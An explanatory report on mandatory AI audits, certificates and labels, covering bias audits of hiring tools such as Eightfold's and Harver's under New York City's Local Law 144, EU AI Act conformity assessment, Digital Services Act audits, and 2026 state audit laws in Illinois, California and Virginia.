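# Mandatory audits and certification labels for AI systems: what they can verify and what they cannot

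## What audits, certificates and labels are, and what they are taken to prove

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a named model, finished product or set of company procedures against expectations stated in advance. Its purpose is to let others hold someone to account. Governments increasingly require such checks of AI systems or the companies that make them, and certificates and labels communicate the results to buyers, job applicants and other people who will never read the report. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes recent American proposals that range from audits of particular uses to private organisations that certify models, a government body that approves systems before release, and assessors who work inside AI companies.

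Eightfold, a company in Santa Clara, California, sells hiring software called the Matching Model, which compares a candidate's skills and experience with a job's requirements and returns a score from zero to five stars. Employers use it mostly in the first round of outside applications. In March 2026, the auditing firm BABL AI examined the model under New York City's Local Law 144. The law requires employers to have such tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary, according to slides from DCWP, the city's consumer and worker protection agency. Eightfold announced the result as "We passed" in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026).

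The pass has three parts: disparate impact (differences in outcome between demographic groups), governance and risk assessment. To test for disparate impact, Eightfold calculated the share of each group that scored at or above the overall median. Across 23.8 million assessments of candidates whose gender was known, the share was 62.8 per cent for women and 60.5 per cent for men. The calculation excluded another 75 million records with no known gender. Men's impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, was about 0.96. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. When Eightfold combined gender with race and ethnicity, the lowest ratio was 0.88, for Asian women. Eightfold ran these tests itself, and BABL AI judged the tests and the documents behind them. The company adds that the audit does not certify the model as "bias-free",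 because no audit can.

Suppose the model gives an applicant two stars, the employer turns her down, and she comes across this page. She may conclude that an outside firm reviewed how the vendor had compared scores by gender and race, and found that the work was done properly. She would probably also want to know whether two stars fairly reflected her experience, what information the rating was based on, and whether her age or a disability counted against her.

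Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, raised such questions when they sued Eightfold in January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that the company gathers information about applicants from outside sources, scores them, and gives them no meaningful chance to see or dispute the result before an employer acts on it. They rely chiefly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that lets people inspect and correct certain reports about themselves. The suit does not claim that the algorithm was biased, as the National Law Review noted in *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), so an impact ratio of 1.0 for every group would not resolve it. Eightfold answers that it is a software company and compiles no dossiers from third-party sources. Its request for dismissal was still pending in July, when MLex published *Eightfold AI files reply in support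 of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

### Requirements, certificates and labels

Much of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from product testing, where two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, maintain the definitions. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated. The requirement may be detailed or general, and it may appear in a law, a standard or a technical specification. Auditors usually call it the criterion, meaning the rule, threshold or requirement against which they judge the target. The definition does not address whether the requirement is a good one. A conformity assessment can also show that the product does not meet the requirement.

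Once an assessor has reviewed the evidence and decided that the target meets the requirement, somebody issues a statement saying so. ISO and IEC call this a declaration if the maker issues it and certification if a third party does. A certificate has a scope, meaning the objects or characteristics it covers, and normally a period of validity. The issuer may repeat its checks to keep the certificate valid, and may suspend or withdraw it. ISO and IEC note that neither a declaration nor certification provides a legal guarantee by itself.

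Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a given kind of assessment. It applies to the assessing body, never to the AI system. It also differs from a personal qualification, such as the certificates that BABL AI's lead auditors hold from ForHumanity, an organisation that certifies individual auditors.

A label is a mark that summarises a certificate or a declaration for people who will not read the report. Whippy (2026), a vendor of recruiting software, announced in April that its AI recruiter had earned the "Warden Assured" mark from the firm Warden AI, and told customers that the product was now "certified for unbiased hiring". Because a label may rest on a declaration instead of a certificate, a mark alone does not prove that an outsider has examined the product.

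### Who does the checking

A first-party check is one the provider carries out on its own product. ISO and IEC also use the term when an outside consultant does the check on the provider's behalf and under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a consumer organisation. ISO and IEC include checks by regulators who enforce consumer protection law in this category. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

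In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so an assessor paid by the company it assesses can still count as a third party. In Eightfold's case, the comparison of scoring rates was a first-party test, and BABL AI's audit of that comparison was a third-party assessment.

Writers on AI use "third party" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which, read literally, could include a colleague from another department. The Center for Democracy and Technology means organisations outside the developer and the deployer, and uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term for assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying. Readers who see the term in a press release learn little from it unless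 they also know who controlled whom.

### How an audit differs from its neighbours

Many researchers now use a definition of an audit from Abeba Birhane and colleagues. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) adopts it to study DNA-analysis software in American forensic laboratories. The definition has four elements: independence, an identified target, "articulated expectations", and the aim of accountability. The last two separate an audit from an evaluation. An evaluation measures how a system performs, for instance by its error rate on a set of test cases. An audit usually contains an evaluation, but somebody must also have said what error rate would be acceptable, and, as Jin and colleagues stress, the audited organisation must face consequences or otherwise have to act on the outcome.

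An audit is harder to distinguish from an inspection, since both end in a finding about conformity. An inspector examines an object and determines whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. An auditor collects information about a product, process or management system and determines how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Testing is narrower than either and determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. For example, calculating an impact ratio is testing, while reading the vendor's records, interviewing its staff and deciding whether the calculation satisfies a rule is auditing.

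An impact assessment is a study of how the use of a system may affect people, and it need not end in a pass or a fail. A rights impact assessment is a study of how that use may affect human or fundamental rights. Kim and colleagues group algorithmic impact assessments with the tools that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. An impact assessment can also become part of an audit, because an auditor may check a company's own assessment of risks and impacts.

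"Assurance" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for an activity broader than auditing. An auditor looks at outcomes after deployment and identifies failures to comply, while an assurance professional also examines the processes behind those outcomes, throughout the system's life, and helps to improve them. Accountants and BABL AI also speak of obtaining assurance, meaning confidence in a conclusion. An assurance level is a stated degree of that confidence, given what the auditor saw and what they took on trust.

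Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, defined auditing much more broadly, as any structured process that checks an entity's behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. By this definition, the conformity assessments in the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published a few months earlier, were audits under another name.

### The steps of an audit

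Mökander and colleagues ask three practical questions about any audit: what is being evaluated, by which metrics, and who is responsible for what. The answers are worked out over six steps: the auditor and the client define the target, choose the criterion, gather evidence, judge it, and report, and then someone acts on the findings. BABL AI divides the work into three phases and Jin and colleagues divide it into five stages, but the sequence is much the same.

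BABL AI's audit of Harver, another hiring-software vendor, shows the steps in practice. Candidates know the product as pymetrics, and the full audit report, from July 2025, accompanies a summary for them, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*. Harver's platform has applicants play games that measure behavioural attributes, then sorts the applicants by percentile rank into "Do Not Recommend", "Recommend" and "Highly Recommend".

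The Harver audit had to define the settings and uses it covered, as well as the product. Harver's clients can move the percentile bands, so the audit specified the default setting, with the cutoff for "Recommend" at the 50th percentile. It covered only recruitment and only candidates who had completed the games. Products from one vendor may also need separate audits. Eightfold's Matching Model and its automated interviewer each have their own, and Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) reports the results for the interviewer.

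What a pass can mean depends on the audit's criteria. BABL AI wrote its criteria to fit the New York law. One of them requires the company to calculate selection rates (the share of each group that gets the favourable outcome) and impact ratios for gender, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations. If a ratio falls below 0.8, the company must explain what may have contributed to it. None of Harver's reported ratios fell that low, but a lower ratio would not have automatically failed this criterion, because an adequate explanation could still have satisfied it.

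BABL AI gathered evidence by inspecting documents, interviewing employees, observing some of the analytical procedures and looking at samples of the test data. Harver had run the tests itself in June 2025, on applicants from the previous year. Evidence can also come from simulations. Eightfold had 1,645 interviews with applicants of known gender for its automated interviewer, but too little data on race and ethnicity, so a large language model simulated the candidates, using 12 personas and names generated for each demographic group.

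BABL AI then gave its opinion on Harver's testing. It found that the company's bias testing and results were prepared "in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria". BABL AI was seeking "reasonable assurance", which it explains as a high level of confidence that does not guarantee finding every material misstatement.

A report should state the limits of the work along with the verdict. BABL AI's report lists nine characteristics that the analysis left out, including age, disability and religion, and excludes certifying the model as "bias-free" from its scope. The last step is acting on the findings. If no result would require anyone to act, the exercise is only an evaluation with a verdict. Depending on the scheme, the vendor may have to repair the system or restrict its use, a certifier may withhold or withdraw a certificate, or a regulator may step in.

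### The six premises

People often conclude much more from an audit result than it shows, and vendors encourage them to. The summary that accompanies the Harver report tells candidates that compliance with the audit requirements ensures "that our tools are fair and unbiased". Jin and colleagues call the worst outcome "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. But even a sound audit does not by itself show that a system respects people's rights. A reader needs six premises to draw that conclusion from an audit or a label.

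1. The measurement shows whether the system meets the criterion, for every group concerned. These include small groups and intersectional ones, meaning people who share two or more protected characteristics, such as Black women over 50.
2. The evidence is sufficient and authentic. The assessor saw enough to support the finding, and what the company handed over was genuine and complete in the respects that matter.
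3. The assessor would have reported a failure. A pass is informative only if the same assessor, faced with a bad system, would have said so.
4. What the assessor examined is what people meet in use: the same version, with the same settings, in the hands of staff who use it as the audit supposed.
5. Readers take from the label what the assessor found, and no more.
6. Meeting the criterion amounts to respecting the right. Here the measure of success is the right itself, as human rights standards define it, and the criterion has to be an adequate stand-in.

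The inference depends on all six premises being true. If each were 90 per cent likely to be true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be about 53 per cent. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, since an assessor reluctant to report a failure may also ask for less evidence.

An audit can be useful even when the conclusion drawn from it rests on a false premise. An audit that overlooks a small group can still expose a large gap between men and women, and a vendor may repair a serious fault because an auditor is coming, even if the label it later puts on its website overstates what the audit proved.

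## What the law requires: who must be assessed, by whom and with what consequence

Laws that require "AI audits" can differ widely in who must be assessed, by whom, against what, and what follows from a bad result. A pass means more under some of these laws than under others.

A company may have up to four kinds of duty. Under a duty to be audited, it must let an outsider examine its system, whatever the outsider finds. Under a duty to publish, it must make the findings, or a summary, public. Under a duty to pass, it may not sell or use the system until the system meets the criterion. Under a duty to assess itself, it must carry out and document a check but needs no outsider. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, imposes duties to be audited and to publish, but sets no score that a hiring tool has to reach. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires the same kind of tool to meet the law's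 requirements before it goes on sale, but its maker may be the only one who checks.

### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer.

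The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. It moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The lawmakers' reason was that the technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were behind schedule.

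Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Later copies of the same type and model share the exemption. If a vendor starts selling a hiring tool to private employers before December 2027, those employers could use it for years without any conformity assessment. Software changes often, though, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The exemption for systems meant for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

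### From classification to CE marking

The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's annotated edition of the Act, gives two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product that needs third-party assessment under EU product law, or a safety component of such a product. Alternatively, its use can appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and public benefits.

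A provider can conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as finding duplicate applications. The provider must write down its reasoning before release, enter the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. This exception never covers a system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them. Software that scores applicants on their skills and experience, as Eightfold's does, would almost certainly remain high-risk.

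Next, the provider must make the system meet the Act's requirements on risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. These requirements are the criteria for the conformity assessment.

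Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page explains. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the Act prescribes "internal control". The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. This procedure does not involve a notified body, which is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. A vendor of hiring software may still hire a private auditor, but the Act does not require one.

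The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that carry a legal presumption of compliance) or the substitute specifications that the Commission can issue. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. If there are still no standards or substitute specifications in December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

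AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For example, a notified body that already assesses medical devices can also assess the AI in them if its existing approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Union made clear in the Omnibus that a product does not need outside assessment just because it contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option as long as the standards or specifications it has applied also cover all the AI requirements. The Omnibus removed machinery from this procedure, and the Commission is to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

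If the assessment succeeds, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the system, its packaging or its documents. A purely digital product can carry the marking in digital form. By adding the marking, the provider declares that the system conforms to the Act and to any other EU law that requires the marking. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". A hiring tool that went through internal control has no such number, because the provider assessed it itself.

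A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the time of the first assessment do not count as substantial.

### What happens when a system falls short

The Act requires a system to pass its assessment, whether the provider or a notified body carries it out. A provider that finds a shortfall in its own check must correct it before release, but does not have to tell anyone outside the company. A notified body can refuse a certificate, which keeps the system off the market.

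Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it, order corrections, have it withdrawn and impose fines. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the same role for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office can enter business premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties on a company that resists, of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. It must publish its non-compliance decisions and name the company in them.

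The AI Office is also responsible for any third-party assessment that a high-risk system in either group needs before release. It must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) object in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* that the Act requires outside control only "in very limited cases". They argue that self-certification contradicts the basic principles of independent oversight in fields such as education, employment and migration, and they propose mandatory third-party audits, repeated over the life of a system. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company that could gain business from such a rule, but their description of the law is accurate. An internal check reveals very little about whether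 the assessor would have reported a failure, because the assessor and the seller are the same company.

The arguments for internal control are mostly practical. It costs providers less, as Berendt and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not depend on how many competent notified bodies exist. If such bodies had to examine every hiring, credit and examination system in Europe before its release, they would probably become a bottleneck. The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity, according to the European Commission's text of the article.

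### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The EU already requires outside audits of online platforms, though these audits don't target AI as such. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the act at least once a year. The Commission designates which services count as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the company has properly assessed and reduced "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. The audit covers recommendation algorithms because they can add to those risks.

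The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has one month to adopt them or explain in writing why it has not. The company later publishes the audit report together with its response.

The first reports came out in late 2024, and they included negative opinions. A platform receives a negative overall opinion if it fails even one obligation, so the opinion alone doesn't show how well it met the others. A negative opinion also carries no automatic penalty. The Commission decides separately whether to investigate, and it can fine a platform for breaking the underlying rules. Even so, these audits have made failures public, which a provider's internal check under the AI Act is unlikely ever to do.

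The Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits will matter more for AI. The European Union treats them as the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is itself a very large platform or search engine, or is built into one. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

Three US states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors, and Virginia is studying whether to license them.

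Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, and it requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law's rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also write, follow, publish and annually update a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems from attack and govern themselves internally.

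Each developer writes its own framework, so an auditor who checks compliance with it applies a standard that the company partly chose. A cautious framework is easier to breach than a vague one, so two companies with clean audits may have met quite different standards. The Transparency Coalition's list of obligations covers audits, publication, reports on new models and summaries of risk assessments, but it includes no duty to withhold a model after a bad audit.

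A more immediate difficulty is finding the auditors. Firms such as BABL AI already sell AI audits, so Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, overstates the problem a little in complaining that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist". But comparing how often a hiring tool recommends men and women is very different work from judging whether a developer has its catastrophic risks under control, and doing the first well is no evidence that a firm can do the second.

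California has started by regulating AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The Government Operations Agency, a state body, must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the term means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

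Registered auditors must display their registration number in advertisements and give the audited company a signed, dated statement that they followed the law. They may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants in good standing can be exempt from some of these obligations because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them.

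The companion law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organisations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must act by 1 January 2028 on how to select and regulate these organisations, and it must convene working groups to identify suitable standards. Each organisation it designates will report every year to the agency and the legislature.

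These California laws regulate auditors but do not require any developer to be audited, so StateScoop's description of them as "California's new audit requirements" could mislead. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". The laws' practical effect will therefore depend on whether other laws, contracts or customers call for an audit.

An early version of SB 813 attached a much larger consequence to passing an assessment. Private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A victim could therefore have lost the case because of a certifier's mistake. Successive digests collected by CalMatters show that legislators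 dropped the presumption before the bill passed.

Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill to reach lawmakers in early 2027.

Illinois has already enacted its audit mandate, but California does not have to open its registry of auditors until 2029, and Virginia has not yet decided whether to license them. Developers may therefore have to choose their first auditors before either state has registered or licensed any.

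### The arguments for and against the state laws

Supporters mainly argue that the public should not have to take a developer's word that its product is safe. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* presents SB 813 as an alternative to relying solely on developers to evaluate their own safeguards. Outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Pritzker also argued that states have to act because the federal government is unwilling to. OpenAI, which such audits would affect, backed both California laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

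The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and helped word the Illinois bill, compares AI auditors with accounting firms. Accountants stake their reputation on every set of accounts they sign, and a single fraud can ruin them, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved the books of the energy company Enron. The example is only partly reassuring, because the risk of ruin did not stop Arthur Andersen from signing.

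Accountants also have established rules about what a correct set of accounts looks like, while AI auditors have much less guidance. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office has instead drawn a comparison with electrical standards and the LEED rating for green buildings. That may describe California's effort better than accountancy does, since the state's working groups have to find suitable standards before anyone can verify much against them.

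The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed both California bills. According to Xinhua, it argued that they would add to regulatory fragmentation by creating a separate California regime for AI auditing and standards while national and international standards were still developing. A developer might then have to pay for several audits of the same safeguards, each against different requirements and by an auditor with different qualifications.

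Europe's experience gives this objection some support. The EU wrote its assessment duties before the standards were ready and then had to postpone those duties. The objection is weaker against the California laws as passed, which impose no audit on developers and leave the working groups free to recommend national or international standards instead of writing local ones. It would be stronger if several states copied Illinois and each defined the audit in its own way.

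### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump in September.

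A company that misses the deadline may well be embarrassed at breaking a promise to the President, but it faces no statutory penalty because the commitment is voluntary, whereas a frontier developer that skips its yearly audit in Illinois breaks the law. It is also unclear what the new auditors will check at first, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Still, the Accord could bring auditors into six of the most important AI companies within weeks, years before California has to open its registry.

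Put to the four questions, the regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Who is assessed | By whom | Against what | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most listed uses (from December 2027) | Providers of hiring, credit, education and similar systems | The provider itself | The Act's high-risk requirements | No lawful sale until corrected; fines or withdrawal if authorities find a breach later |
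| AI Act, biometrics (from December 2027) | Providers of biometric systems | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies the standards | The same requirements | No certificate or no declaration, so no lawful sale |
| AI Act, regulated products (from August 2028) | Makers of products such as medical devices | A notified body or the maker, depending on the product law | Product law plus the Act's requirements | No lawful sale until corrected |
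| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines, yearly | An independent auditor whom the platform pays | The duties in that act | Published report and written response; possible investigation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Major frontier developers, yearly | An independent third party | State safety duties, including a framework the developer writes | Disclosure under the law's publication rules |
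| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No developer has to be | Registered auditors (from 2029) and designated verification organisations | State law, and standards still to be identified | No new penalty for the audited company; auditors who break the rules can lose their registration |
| White House Accord | Six companies that agreed to it | Outside auditors whom they hire | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | No statutory penalty |

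## Bias audits: comparing selection rates between groups

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, so its Local Law 144 has the longest record to study. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The audits are based on a single comparison of how often a tool favours members of different groups.

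### Which tools need an audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. An employer needs an audit if the output will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. Under the city's rules, this applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview and a reference therefore doesn't need an audit, even if another employer needs one for the same software. The law also doesn't cover searching a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, because they are not yet applicants.

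An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer is responsible for meeting this requirement, but it can rely on an audit commissioned by the vendor. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios described below, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use such a tool and what the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

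Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer can therefore comply while publishing a very poor result. It may still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, but DCWP does not enforce those laws and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

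### Selection rates and impact ratios

Under the city's rules, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool moves forward or puts in a particular class. The group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

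The women's selection ratio in this example just meets the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78, below the rule's threshold of 0.8, and an investigator might have wanted an explanation. The ratio alone does not prove unlawful discrimination or rule it out.

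The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a tool advances 99 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women. The women's impact ratio is 0.91, which looks acceptable, yet the tool rejects women ten times as often as men. For a few tools, the ratio has to be read in reverse because being selected is a disadvantage. A plagiarism detector, for example, selects people by flagging them for possible cheating.

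Many tools give a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The median is close to the real cutoff for Harver's games, which by default recommend candidates from the 50th percentile up, but it is far below the cutoff for an employer that interviews only the few top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The published audit would give the women's ratio as 0.96. If the employer then interviews the top 100 scorers, 70 men and 30 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.43, which the audit would not include.

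Auditors must do these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. They may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data if they report its numbers and justify the exclusion. The city's rules include an invented example of an audit, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit". White applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women have one of 0.33. The groups are tiny, so chance could explain much of this. The rules treat the audit as complete regardless of these ratios, and they would not stop the employer from using the tool.

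### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The city forbids auditors from guessing it, by hand or with software, so an audit leaves these applicants out of the ratios and reports only how many there were. The published ratios can be badly wrong if the tool treats these applicants differently from everyone else.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how wrong. Take a group with n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and suppose that x further applicants are of unknown group. At one extreme, all x belong to this group and the tool rejected every one of them. At the other, all x belong to it and the tool selected every one. The group's true selection rate must therefore lie between these limits:

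s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Dividing the lower and upper limits of a group's selection rate by the top group's rate gives bounds for its impact ratio. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 known members of a group, another 60 applicants are of unknown group, and the top group's rate is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9, which looks acceptable. The lower limit for the selection rate is 45 ÷ 160, or 0.28, and the upper limit is 105 ÷ 160, or 0.66, so the true impact ratio could lie anywhere from 0.56 to 1.31. At the upper end, this group would have the highest rate and become the benchmark, and the group previously at the top would have a ratio of 0.76.

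Gerchick and colleagues present the bounds as a demonstration; nobody expects all 60 people to belong to one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that applicants whose group is unknown divide among the groups in the same proportions as the rest. If the group in the example makes up a quarter of the known applicants, it gets 15 of the 60, and the range narrows to 0.78–1.04. They preferred the wider bounds, partly because earlier research on how employers collect such data suggested that people with missing data are unlikely to be representative of the rest.

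An employer could narrow the range without learning anyone's race or sex, because it knows which of the applicants with unknown demographics the tool selected. Suppose the tool selected 27 of the 60 and rejected 33. The worst case for the group is now that all 33 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the 27 selected ones do, which gives a ratio of 0.68. The best case is the reverse, which gives a ratio of 1.13. Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish the selection rate of applicants with unknown demographics, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws should.

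The problem is much larger in some real audits. Eightfold's 2026 audit included 23.8 million assessments of people of known gender and left out 75 million others. If half of the known group were men, the formula would allow men's true rate to be anywhere from about 8 to 95 per cent. The true rate is almost certainly far from both extremes, and the reported ratio of 0.96 may well be close to the true ratio. But that conclusion depends on an assumption about the missing 75 million that the audit's arithmetic cannot test. BABL AI had also passed the same product in 2023 and 2024, when the data lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by the firm that described a tool as having failed in any respect. Clients with bad results may not publish them, so this is weak evidence about the firm's strictness, but it does mean that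 readers can learn little from a pass the firm has given.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team that includes two researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. Because a report can cover several tools or jobs, the 44 reports contained 116 audits. The team copied these into one dataset and checked them by hand against the originals.

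In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios appeared only when the auditor broke the results down by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group of applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The figure of 53 per cent is less alarming than it sounds because each audit contains many ratios, most of them above 0.8. In an earlier sample of 13 reports, 96 per cent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. If each of the roughly 30 ratios in a report had an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 70 per cent of reports would contain at least one that did. Some low ratios will reflect real disparities, and others will be chance results from small groups.

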